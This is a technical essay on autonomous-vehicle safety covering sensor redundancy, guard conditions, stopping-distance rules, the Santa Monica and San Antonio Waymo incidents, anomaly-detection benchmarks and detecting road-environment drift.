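How often two channels miss the same object depends on the equipment, the density of the fog and what the car has to detect, so developers have to measure it for each design. Fränzle and Hein cite work in which object detection rates often fell below two-thirds in poor visibility. If two channels each missed a third of all objects, both would miss 1 object in 9 even if their errors were fully independent.

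A test can reveal shared causes without waiting for crashes. Out of a million objects, the camera in the earlier example misses about 1,000. If the errors are independent, the radar should miss about one of those 1,000. If 1% of misses share a cause, it should miss about 11. But the car has no record of an object that neither sensor registered, so testers need another source, such as objects they have placed on a track or images in which people have labelled every object by hand.

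### Rewriting the condition for a manoeuvre

Fränzle and Hein accept that perception will keep making errors and try to stop those errors from becoming dangerous decisions. Many manoeuvres have a guard condition that must be true before the car may begin. The guard usually combines many percepts, which are individual outputs of perception such as "there is a pedestrian in this spot". Some wrong percepts don't change whether the guard comes out true or false, so a well-written guard can be wrong less often than the percepts it uses.

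Their example is a car that comes up behind an obstacle and considers moving into the oncoming lane to pass it. The software divides the surroundings into a grid of cells and labels what it finds in each. The guard has two parts:

guard = necessary AND safe

"Necessary" is true if any cell in the relevant stretch of the car's own lane contains an obstacle. This check tolerates many errors. If the software mistakes a bin for a tyre or detects only one corner of the bin, "necessary" is still true. Placing the obstacle too near only lengthens the detour, and placing it too far away does no harm if the error is within the safety margin.

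"Safe" is true if the oncoming lane is free. In the simplified version, the software checks for pedestrians up to 20 cells ahead, cars from 4 cells behind to 40 ahead, and motorcycles from 1 cell behind to 60 ahead, across a lane five cells wide. This requires 635 statements, and if even one is wrongly true, "Safe" becomes false. If each statement were wrongly true once in 1,000 times, independently of the others, the software would classify an empty lane as occupied 47% of the time.

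The remedy is to rephrase the guard using facts about the world. Fränzle and Hein calculate the effect for a different, much simpler case, flat obstacles in a patch of road with 15 cells. They assume that an obstacle matters only if it covers at least six cells, because the car can straddle smaller ones or steer round them within its lane. The conditions "at least one cell reports an obstacle" and "at least six cells report an obstacle" would then be equivalent if perception were perfect, but they differ greatly when it is not. The next table assumes that each cell detects an obstacle 85% of the time and falsely reports one 20% of the time.

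| Reports required | False alarm on an empty road | Detection of an obstacle covering exactly six cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 99.9998% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

Requiring six reports instead of one reduces false alarms about 16-fold, but detection falls to 83.4%, close to the 85% of a single cell. The rewritten guard gives about a third as many false alarms as a single cell, so in this respect it is safer than perception, consistent with the title.

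The safest threshold depends on which error is dangerous. A false alarm about an obstacle in the car's own lane could send it needlessly into the oncoming lane, so a high threshold is useful there. When the car checks whether the oncoming lane is free, missing an obstacle is worse than a false alarm. With a threshold of six, the car would miss a six-cell obstacle in almost 17% of cases, compared with about 2 in a million with a threshold of one. The overtaking guard combines both checks, which call for different thresholds, and Fränzle and Hein acknowledge that such combinations may require compromises.

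Another proposal describes how software could find the best wording for the guard automatically. Some combinations of percepts cannot occur in reality, such as an obstacle that covers only one cell when all relevant obstacles cover six. The designer can choose either answer for these combinations without changing what the guard means. An optimisation program then selects the answers that give the highest detection rate while keeping false alarms below a set limit. If no selection meets the limit, rewording the guard cannot make it safe enough.

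The basic method lists every combination of statements, so the list doubles with each added statement. Twenty statements give more than a million combinations, and the overtaking example has 635 statements. Fränzle and Hein shorten the calculation by grouping combinations that have the same probability, which works if the cells are interchangeable. In 2024 they were still implementing the procedure and had no experimental results.

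The figures in the table are exact if cells make errors independently and at known rates, but neither assumption is reliable on the road. Suppose a wet, black piece of tyre absorbs so much laser light that, once in 1,000 encounters, all six of its cells report nothing. With a threshold of one, the probability of a miss rises from about 2 in a million to more than 130 in a million. Fränzle and Hein expect neighbouring cells to be dependent and leave this to later work, although they consider the effect similar in kind. Their claim that a finer grid improves the results exponentially is especially open to doubt, because dividing one cell into four does not provide four independent observations if all four depend on the same laser echo.

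Incorrect assumptions about error rates can cause less obvious problems. All six cells of an obstacle report correctly in only 38% of cases. Much of the 83.4% detection rate therefore depends on false reports from neighbouring cells, which bring the count up to six. If a better sensor reduced false reports from 20% to 5% per cell, detection at a threshold of six would drop to about 54%. The developer could correct this by lowering the threshold, but only after noticing that the error rate had changed.

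The method also depends on the assumption that dangerous obstacles cover more than one cell. An upright steel rod might cover only one and still damage the car badly. With a threshold of one, the guard would report the rod 99% of the time, but with a threshold of six, it would do so only 12% of the time. The rewritten guard tolerates a few scattered false reports, but for the same reason it can miss a real obstacle that is smaller than the designers expected.

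### Driving for what the car cannot see

For people and objects that are out of view, a car can choose a speed at which it could stop within the distance it can see to be clear. If v is its speed, t its reaction time, a its braking and d that distance, the rule is

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

The left side is the stopping distance, as in the opening braking example. Solving for the highest permissible speed gives

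v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

With 8 metres of sight, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the speed limit v is about 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. If the reaction takes a full second, the limit falls to 20 km/h, and halving the braking instead has almost the same effect. On ice that allows braking of only 1 m/s², the limit is 13 km/h. The rule therefore protects against a hidden obstacle only if the car has a reasonable estimate of the road's grip, and black ice can hide how little grip there is.

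Software that follows the rule does not need to identify what may be out of view, because a low enough speed gives the car time to stop for a child, a dog or a fallen bicycle. If the rule's assumptions hold, the car will not hit anything stationary that comes into view at distance d or farther.

People who run out from the side are harder to allow for. Someone can emerge from between parked cars at any point along the street, even a metre in front of the bumper, and a car moving at any useful speed could not stop in time. Slowing down still reduces the danger. Suppose a child appears 1 metre to the side of the car's path and runs towards it at 3 m/s, reaching it a third of a second later. At 8 m/s, the car covers 2.7 metres in that time and needs 9.3 metres to stop. If the car is less than 2.7 metres away when the child appears, its front passes before the child reaches its path, though the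 child may run into its side. If the car is more than 9.3 metres away, it can stop in time. Its front can hit the child only if the car is within the 6.7 metres between those distances. At 5 m/s, this stretch shrinks to 2.9 metres, and any impact is slower.

An automated car's software has to estimate where people are likely to emerge, because a car that allowed for a running child behind every vehicle would have to drive very slowly through most cities. One of the clearest cases is a school during drop-off, when children are likely to step out from behind vehicles.

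### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car without a driver or passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that fire department responders examined and released her.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (3 March 2026), the car had dropped off a passenger outside the school, turned left and was heading north at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The car braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph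 school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The account does not give an impact speed, sight distance or probable cause.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company presents the difference as evidence of a safety benefit.

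These figures can be compared with the sight-distance rule. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph before impact must have been about 8 metres away when the girl came into view. The highest safe speed for 8 metres is 16 mph. The actual reaction time, braking and distance are not public, but the main result hardly depends on them. Braking that takes a car from 17 to 6 mph over a certain distance would, over the same distance, stop one travelling at

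√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph.

A slower car also covers less ground before it starts to brake, so if Waymo's speeds are correct, the same car with the same reaction time and braking would have stopped short of the girl from 15 mph. This assumes the slower car was the same distance from her when she appeared, but on the real street it would have been further back. She had also crossed most of the car's width before the impact, so a few more tenths of a second might have been enough for her to get clear.

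In Waymo's comparison, a human driver hits the girl at 14 mph. Under the same assumptions, that corresponds to a driver who is also travelling at 17 mph but reacts after 0.85 seconds instead of 0.5. The faster reaction is an advantage, since an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But the comparison starts when the girl appears, so it leaves out whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly after seeing the queue outside a school.

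Federal regulators are examining that choice of speed. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car exercised appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. NHTSA reports other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. It says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB, drawing on video, describes a queue at a stop sign. In both accounts, before anything on board could have detected the girl, the car had cues that a child might emerge.

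Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably above the 15 mph limit moments before the crash. This is plausible, but the published facts do not establish it. The car had recently turned from a stop sign and may still have been speeding up. With the 8 metres estimated above, an acceleration of about 1.5 m/s², ordinary for city driving, would have taken it from 15 mph at the end of the zone to 17 mph when she appeared. The car's speed log would show whether it broke the limit.

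### What slower driving costs

The farther the car drives at a lower speed, the more travel time it adds. The table uses the same half-second reaction time and braking of 6 m/s² for a 200-metre stretch with parked or queuing vehicles.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time for 200 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 13.3 m | 20.0 s |
| 9 m/s (32 km/h) | 11.3 m | 22.2 s |
| 8 m/s (29 km/h) | 9.3 m | 25.0 s |
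| 7 m/s (25 km/h) | 7.6 m | 28.6 s |
| 6 m/s (22 km/h) | 6.0 m | 33.3 s |
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 4.6 m | 40.0 s |

Each further 1 m/s reduction in speed adds more travel time and shortens the stopping distance by less. Over 200 metres, slowing from 10 to 9 m/s adds 2.2 seconds and shortens the stopping distance by 2 metres, while slowing from 6 to 5 m/s adds 6.7 seconds and shortens it by 1.4 metres. In Santa Monica, driving at 15 instead of 17 mph would have added 3.5 seconds over the same distance.

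The delay is small if the car slows only where its view is short and people are likely to emerge. On a 5-kilometre trip with 400 metres of such streets, driving those 400 metres at 6 m/s instead of 8 m/s adds 17 seconds. Driving the whole trip at 6 m/s instead of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) would add almost eight minutes.

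## Recognising an unfamiliar situation

Cameras and lidar can easily sense a sofa in the lane on a clear day, but the car can still make a dangerous mistake if its perception software has no category for sofas and confidently labels it as something else. Out-of-distribution detection, also called novelty or anomaly detection, tries to catch such mistakes by flagging unfamiliar inputs.

### Confidence and energy

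Many perception networks learn from Cityscapes, whose labels sort street scenes into 19 classes such as road, person, car and vegetation. For each pixel, the network calculates a score for every class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_c)

Here f_k is the score for class k, and the sum runs over all classes c. The probabilities always add up to 1, and the list has no entry for "something else". The next table uses invented scores for a network with three classes.

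| Input | Car | Person | Road | Highest probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 8 | 12 | 7 | 97.6% "person" | 12.02 |
| Sofa | 2 | 6 | 1 | 97.6% "person" | 6.02 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same in both rows, so it gives the sofa the same probability of being a person as the pedestrian. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) write that networks with a closed set of classes tend to be overconfident even about objects missing from their training data. Training rewards a network for separating the known classes and puts little constraint on its output for anything else. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) note that networks can assign high confidence to physically impossible results, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air.

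The simplest detector flags an input when its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold, so it would miss this sofa. A variant divides all the scores by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax, but it would again treat both rows alike. The energy score also takes account of how large the scores are:

E = T log Σ exp(f_c / T)

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues write the formula so that a higher value means a more familiar input. With T = 1, a threshold of 9 accepts the pedestrian and flags the sofa. The method works only if unfamiliar objects produce lower scores. A sofa with glossy panels, for example, might score 12 for "car" and be accepted.

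### Disagreement and reconstruction

Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs. If four of them label the sofa as a car, a person, a wall and a car, the software can flag the object as unfamiliar. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that takes less computation, runs a single network several times with different parts switched off at random. But networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake, in which case comparing their outputs won't reveal it.

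Models can also disagree for reasons other than novelty. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) compares two models that learned the same task by different training methods. On real driving data, their disagreements exposed clear model failures, most often in situations that looked normal. Such disagreements help engineers find errors, but an alarm based on them doesn't necessarily mean that the scene is new or that the car will make a mistake. As Fraunhofer IKS points out, high uncertainty means only that many different outcomes are possible.

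Reconstruction methods train a network to redraw road scenes and then compare the redrawn image with the original. A network trained on cars and asphalt but not on sofas should redraw a sofa on the road badly, so the sofa should show up as a difference between the two images. Bogdoll applies a similar idea to camera and lidar data together, using a model that learns from unlabelled recordings what normal driving looks like. However, a very capable model may redraw the sofa accurately, and a weak one may also garble ordinary foliage.

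### Asking only whether the road is free

Road-obstacle segmentation divides the surface ahead into drivable and non-drivable areas, and counts anything standing on the road as an obstacle, whether or not it belongs to a known class. The car therefore doesn't need to identify a sofa to avoid hitting it. This method also prevents disputes about whether a rickshaw is a new kind of object or an unusual car.

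Developers can train a network to recognise unfamiliar objects by using substitute anomalies, usually objects from unrelated image collections. In *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022) trained a network to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes for such objects, and found that this worked better than other recent methods. The detector's performance depends partly on how closely the substitutes resemble the unfamiliar objects on the road.

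The narrower question does not cover hazards that are not objects on the road. The software may correctly report that the road is free while a police officer at the kerb is signalling the car to stop.

### Consistency over time and between detectors

*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) argues that detectors should work on video instead of single frames, because a real obstacle stays in place from one frame to the next. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a patch of road in 1% of frames, and the car reacts only after three flagged frames in a row. This lowers the false-alarm rate to one in a million if the errors are independent, but barely lowers it if they come from a dark stain that looks like an object in every frame. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames also delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres.

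The car can also compare data from different sensors. If the camera software labels a patch as flat road but the lidar measures points half a metre above it, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down without knowing what is there.

Checks can also compare the outputs of detectors that look for different things in the same image. *Resilience Revisited* (Trapp, 2025) shows a design in which separate detectors for body parts verify the output of a person detector. A sofa mislabelled as a person would fail this check because it has no human head or arms. The check has to allow for people who are partly hidden, such as a pedestrian whose legs are behind a parked car.

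### Current benchmark results

Researchers compare these methods on road images in which people have marked the unfamiliar objects. The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark has two main sets: an anomaly track of 100 images from the web, with 26 types of unfamiliar object anywhere in the scene, and an obstacle track of 327 images, with 31 types of object on the road ahead. Developers submit their results to a server that keeps the correct labels private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the answers. Fishyscapes is an older benchmark. According to *Mask2Anomaly* (2023), its Lost & Found part, which shows small objects on real streets, has 275 test images.

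*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests to lidar. Its 72 driving sequences contain objects the researchers came across by chance in traffic and objects they placed on the road, including buckets, chairs and surfboards.

Two measures are common. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of normal pixels or lidar points that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels or points that are anomalous, averaged over all thresholds. The results below come from *OoDDINO* (2025), *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) and *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

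| Test data | Method | Average precision | False positives at 95% detection | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Highest softmax probability | 40.3% | 10.4% | *OoDDINO* |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | RPL, from 2023 | 70.6% | 2.5% | *OoDDINO* |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | OoDDINO, built on RPL | 93.1% | 0.06% | *OoDDINO* |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Road-aware method with CLIP | 92.8% | 2.9% | *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation* |
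| STU lidar, validation set | Ensemble of networks | 6.9% | 37.3% | *Relative Energy Learning* |
| STU lidar, validation set | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.2% | 79.8% | *Relative Energy Learning* |

The two best camera methods have impressive results, but these are self-reported. The lidar rows list simple baselines for newer methods to improve on, so they don't show that lidar is worse at this task.

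The rarity of anomalies also affects average precision. Unfamiliar objects fill 13.8% of the pixels in the anomaly track, but only 0.12% in the obstacle track. If a detector caught 95% of anomalous pixels and flagged 2.9% of normal ones, about 85% of the pixels it flagged in the anomaly track would be anomalous, compared with about 9% in the obstacle track. The lidar ensemble shows the same effect. It ranks a random anomalous point as more suspicious than a random normal point 91% of the time, but its average precision is only 7%.

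A detector can also score well on pixels while missing most of the objects. Suppose a test contains a sofa that fills 9,500 pixels and ten bricks of 50 pixels each. A detector that finds the sofa and misses every brick has still found 95% of the anomalous pixels. *OoDIS* (2024) therefore labels each object separately in images from both camera benchmarks, and STU also scores whole objects. When scored by object, the lidar ensemble found about 18% of the unfamiliar objects, and its combined score implies that only about 6% of the objects it reported were unfamiliar.

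The conditions in these tests are also fairly mild, but a car needs its detector to work in extreme weather too. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for their limited range and proposes one with more varied weather. For SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues collected 85 extra images taken at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because they differed too much from the training data.

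### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Dangerously novel scenes are far rarer on the road than in any benchmark. Suppose that 1 scene in 100,000 is dangerously novel, and that a detector catches 95% of these scenes but also raises an alarm in 1% of all others. In ten million scenes, it would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 alarms would be correct.

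If a scene lasts ten seconds, each car has a false alarm about every 17 minutes. A car that stopped at every alarm would make at least one unnecessary stop on about six in ten 15-minute rides, and each stop in traffic risks a rear-end collision. If the cars called for human help instead, a fleet of 1,000 would place one false call every second. At 30 seconds per call, false alarms alone would keep 30 people busy around the clock. A genuine call would come about every 18 minutes, so the staff would have good reason to expect each call to be false.

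To reduce false alarms to one per true alarm, the detector could flag only about 1 in 100,000 ordinary scenes. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take roughly 300,000 ordinary scenes without a false alarm. The two main SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets contain 427 images in total.

A second check that rejects 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones would leave about 11 false alarms for each true one, and the two stages together would catch 90% of the dangerous scenes. This assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, but a realistic mural of a street may fool both every time a car passes.

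The alarm is more useful if it triggers a mild response, because it can be good enough for slowing down even when it is far too unreliable for stopping. In this example, a response is worthwhile if its benefit in a dangerous scene is more than about 1,053 times the harm or delay it causes in an ordinary one. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h for 200 metres takes 3.6 seconds longer, which adds about 0.4% to travel time at one false alarm every 17 minutes. The lower speed can prevent a collision, as in the earlier braking example.

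### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Better detectors will reduce false alarms, but there are theoretical limits to what they can guarantee. Fang and colleagues study a detector that learns only from familiar data and must then separate familiar inputs from novel ones. They call detection learnable if, for every pairing of familiar and novel data under consideration, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow. They prove that detection is not learnable when all possible pairings are considered.

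One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can be either familiar or novel. For example, a plastic bag on the road may look identical whether it is empty or hides a concrete block. Suppose, with exaggerated numbers, that such images make up 10% of familiar data, where the bag is empty, and 50% of novel data, where it hides the block. Let α be the share of novel cases in traffic. If the detector flags all the bags, its error is 0.1(1 − α). If it lets them pass, its error is 0.5α. Flagging is better only when α exceeds one in six, but α cannot be estimated from the training data because they contain no novel cases.

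The problem extends beyond unknown proportions. A later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar results for the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input above a random novel one, a measure that does not depend on α.

Detection can fail even without overlap. For example, there might be a million equally common types of harmless roadside object that share no features a detector could learn. If the training data contain 10,000 of these types, the detector cannot distinguish the other 990,000 from dangerous objects. It must either raise false alarms for 99% of harmless objects or let dangerous ones through. More data would help if the number of types stopped at a million, but the theorem also covers any larger number. The exact theorem applies to families of detectors that have limited complexity and can accept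 infinitely many inputs as familiar, which includes ordinary neural networks when the possible inputs are unlimited.

Fang and colleagues prove that suitable networks can learn to detect novel inputs if the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for camera images, and novel inputs never overlap with familiar ones. This guarantee is of no practical use to a carmaker because it depends on sampling a sizeable fraction of the possible images. For a camera with one million pixels and 256 levels for each of three colours, the number of possible images has over 7 million digits.

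The resemblance between inputs is a better reason for optimism. Pictures of different sofas have a lot in common, unlike the million types in the example. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection is learnable when a minimum distance separates familiar inputs from novel ones, although the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. A lack of overlap between the two is not enough. They suggest that existing methods may work in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have properties like this.

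Some road hazards differ more than others from familiar scenes. A sofa looks very different from anything a road detector treats as free road. A stop sign in a worker's hand looks much more like an ordinary stop sign, and the two may look the same if the hand is out of view. The difference also has to be present in the features that the network calculates, and a network can map two very different images to nearly the same features.

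The theorem rules out a detector with a guarantee against every kind of novelty, but it doesn't predict a false-alarm rate or show that a car will miss a sofa. Each method relies on an assumption. For instance, the energy score works only if novel objects produce low scores, and reconstruction works only if it redraws them badly. A developer can test the assumption on the hazards that the detector is meant to catch. Combining methods with different assumptions covers more hazards but also adds false alarms. Five detectors that each raise independent false alarms in 1% of scenes would together raise about 5,000 for each dangerously novel scene.

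### Interpreting the scene instead

A car could also try to identify what is in front of it. Vision-language models learn from large collections of images and text, which include many pictures of sofas, escaped horses and people in costume. Such a model might recognise a sofa on the road even if no sofa appears in the driving data.

Anomaly detectors already use these models. The road-aware method in the table combines a spatial filter with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase, and needs no retraining. On the obstacle track, it raised average precision by 4.7 percentage points and lowered false positives by 2.4 points compared with Maskomaly, an earlier detector. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a gain of 6.4 points in average precision over Mask2Anomaly on the anomaly track. In both cases, the developers ran the tests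 themselves. The scores measure how well a method marks the unfamiliar object, not whether a car would understand the situation or choose a safe path.

Reasoning models work through the scene in several steps before they answer. They could help most with new combinations of familiar things. In the earlier example of a worker holding up a stop sign, an anomaly detector may find nothing unusual, while a reasoning model might conclude that the car should wait for the sign to turn. It might also conclude that the car has to cross a solid line to get past the sofa. Bogdoll instead handles such cases in training, with a reward that permits a car to break a traffic rule when the situation requires it.

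Reasoning takes time, and in the braking example a delay of one second was enough to cause a collision. A sofa that comes into view 100 metres ahead leaves more time. At 50 km/h, the car needs 23 metres to stop, so it has about five and a half seconds to interpret the scene before it must brake.

This suggests giving the two jobs to separate software. Trapp proposes a "safety player" that serves only as the last line of defence and a "counter-player" that tries to drive usefully without triggering it. The counter-player can use artificial intelligence and cloud data because it is outside the safety-critical path. The safety player reports a level of alertness between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no, so the counter-player can change its plan early. A reasoning model could serve as the counter-player, and if it mistook the sofa for a shadow, the safety player would still brake. The arrangement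 helps less with the held stop sign, because the lane into the roadworks may be free when the car enters it, and then nothing would trigger the safety player until an oncoming car appeared.

Supporters of broad pretraining argue that it leaves fewer situations unfamiliar to the car, because much of what is rare in driving data is common on the internet. In Koopman's example, 100,000 equally rare types of surprise together occur once per million miles. If pretraining enabled the car to handle 90% of these types correctly, it would meet one dangerous surprise per 10 million miles.

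However, a model can give a plausible explanation that is wrong. Suppose it misinterprets one in ten encounters with the types it has learned. The distance between dangerous surprises then falls to about 5 million miles. The model would explain nearly half of the remaining surprises confidently but wrongly, so a detector that looks for uncertainty may miss them. Pretraining would still have reduced the danger by a factor of five, which is a strong argument for using it, but this figure depends on two invented percentages that need to be measured on scenes that were hard to foresee.

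Such tests are difficult to design because a model trained on much of the internet may already have encountered the objects in any public benchmark. Good results could then reflect memory rather than an ability to handle something new. Testers can stage new combinations and keep them private, and they should score the car's path as well as the explanation. They can also check whether the explanation reflects how the model chose the path, for example by erasing the worker from the images and running the scene again. If the car still waits at the sign, the model did not base its decision on the worker, even if its explanation sounded sensible.

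## When the road environment changes

A street can become dangerous without containing any unfamiliar objects. For example, water can collect in a dip that was dry an hour earlier, or a city can reverse a one-way street overnight. A novelty detector may not raise an alarm in either case, even though the car's usual behaviour is no longer safe.

### How fast the change comes, and what it changes

A flood, fallen debris or smoke can alter a street within minutes, so the first cars to arrive must handle the change with the software they already have. Snow and leaf cover build up over days or weeks and return every year, which gives a company time to test and collect data. New road layouts, new types of vehicle and the driving habits of another city last for years. A company can retrain its models for these, but until it does, its cars may repeat the same mistake on every trip.

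An environmental change can affect what the sensors receive, what the car ought to do, or both. If x is the input and y the correct response, their joint probability splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) describes which response is correct for it. Researchers call a change in P(x) covariate shift and a change in P(y | x) concept drift.

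| Time scale | Input changes, right action does not | Right action changes, input looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A lorry sheds packing foam along the verge | Water in a dip rises from 5 to 60 cm |
| Seasonal | Leaves cover a lane marking | Black ice forms on a road that looks damp |
| Lasting | The bus company repaints its buses | In a new city, oncoming drivers often turn left the moment the light goes green |

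Many changes affect both how a road looks and which rules apply there. The December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, which affected nearly one-third of the city according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), darkened the traffic lights and changed who had to give way.

The changes in the right-hand column are harder for a car to detect because the inputs look ordinary. The car needs other evidence, such as slipping wheels, the behaviour of nearby drivers or a weather alert.

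### What a domain limit can catch

An operational design domain protects a car from a change in the road environment only if the domain lists the condition that changed and the car or the company can measure the change.

Domain-monitoring software checks a reading against each limit on the list. The car's position on the map shows whether it is on an approved street, and a thermometer warns of frost. Lidar can measure visibility. If the map shows a building 120 metres ahead but no echoes return from beyond 15 metres, smoke or fog has probably cut the view to about 15 metres. With a half-second reaction and braking of 6 m/s², the sight-distance rule then allows at most 39 km/h. If the domain sets a minimum visibility of 20 metres, the car should look for a place to stop.

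Water depth is much harder to monitor. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech says in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that cars generally lack equipment to measure it and struggle to estimate it precisely. A company that excludes deep water from its domain therefore has to rely on stand-ins such as rainfall, official alerts and maps of low-lying roads. A burst water main can flood a street on a dry day without changing any weather readings. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked Waymo how a car would respond to such a flood and received no answer.

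A condition missing from the list has no monitor at all. A car on firefighting foam could have every reading within its limits.

### Drift across a fleet

Drift detection looks for gradual changes that a single trip would not reveal. Each day, a company can record some quantity for the whole fleet, such as the share of mapped lane markings that its cars fail to find. A cumulative sum test adds up the daily excess over the normal level:

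C_today = max(0, C_yesterday + x − b − k)

Here x is today's share, b is the normal share and k is an allowance for chance. The software raises an alarm when C passes a set limit. For example, suppose a fleet normally misses 2% of markings, the allowance is 0.5 percentage points and the limit is 3 points. If leaves raise the share to 4%, C grows by 1.5 points a day and passes the limit on the third day. If the share settles at 2.4%, C stays at zero, apart from daily fluctuations. A smaller allowance would catch this change but cause more false alarms.

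A three-day delay is acceptable for leaves but far too long for a flood. The average can also hide a serious local change. If a city has 10,000 markings and roadworks erase all 50 on one street, the share rises by less than 0.5 points and the test does not detect the change, although every car on that street is affected. Testing each street separately would find the problem, but there would be fewer observations per street and many more chances of a false alarm.

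Detecting concept drift requires records of consequences, such as hard braking, near misses and requests for remote assistance. These accumulate only after cars start to make mistakes or get into difficulty.

### Comparing the map with the street

A car with a detailed map can look for lasting changes the first time it passes them. The software aligns current lidar points and camera images with the map, then searches for differences, such as a moved kerb or a missing sign. It also has to distinguish a missing sign from one hidden behind a parked lorry.

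Assume that the sensors miss an existing sign on 5% of trips and that 1 sign in 1,000 has disappeared since the last check. After one car fails to find a sign, the probability that it has gone is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 2%.

After three cars in a row fail to find it, the probability is 89% if their misses are independent. If the same lorry blocked all three views, the second and third misses add almost no evidence.

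The fleet can thus correct its map quickly, but the first car to reach the change has only weak evidence that the map is wrong. It can make the safer assumption, for instance by approaching the junction as if the stop sign were still there.

The comparison covers only features on the map. A new rule about turning at certain hours may change only the text on a small sign. Water and ice don't move kerbs or buildings, so what the car senses can match its map almost perfectly even as it drives into a flood.

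Stored road heights could help estimate the depth of standing water, because the water's surface is level. If the edge of a pool lies 15 metres before the lowest point of a dip with a 4% slope, the water is about 60 cm deep at that point. This estimate assumes the road beneath is intact. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) warns that shallow-looking water can hide washed-out pavement, stalled vehicles and fast currents. It is unclear whether any robotaxi company estimates depth this way.

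### Estimating grip from wheel slip

A braking wheel turns slightly more slowly than the car's motion would suggest. The difference is called slip:

slip = (v − ωr) / v

where v is the car's speed, ω the wheel's rate of rotation and r its radius. On a slippery road, the wheel reaches high slip at a much lower braking force, so software can estimate the available grip by comparing force with slip.

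Gentle driving reveals little about how much grip the road offers. Braking at 1 m/s² requires a friction coefficient (the braking force divided by the car's weight) of about 0.1. Dry asphalt offers roughly 0.8 and ice can offer as little as 0.1, so a gentle stop can succeed on either. In an emergency, a car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at only 1 m/s² needs 103 metres to stop, compared with 23 metres in the opening example. Braking hard for a moment would reveal more, but it would disturb passengers and could surprise the driver behind.

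Small measurement errors also have a large effect on the calculated slip. At a true speed of 10 m/s and a wheel speed of 9.8 m/s, slip is 2%. If the speed measurement is off by up to 1%, the calculated slip can be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. The measurement also describes only the surface under the tyres, while the car needs information about the surface ahead. Reports from cars that have just driven there can provide this until the surface changes again.

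### San Antonio, 20 April 2026

A self-driving car can detect a hazard and still respond badly. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio. Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that was potentially too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Floodwater then swept it into Salado Creek, as AccuWeather reports. Nobody was hurt.

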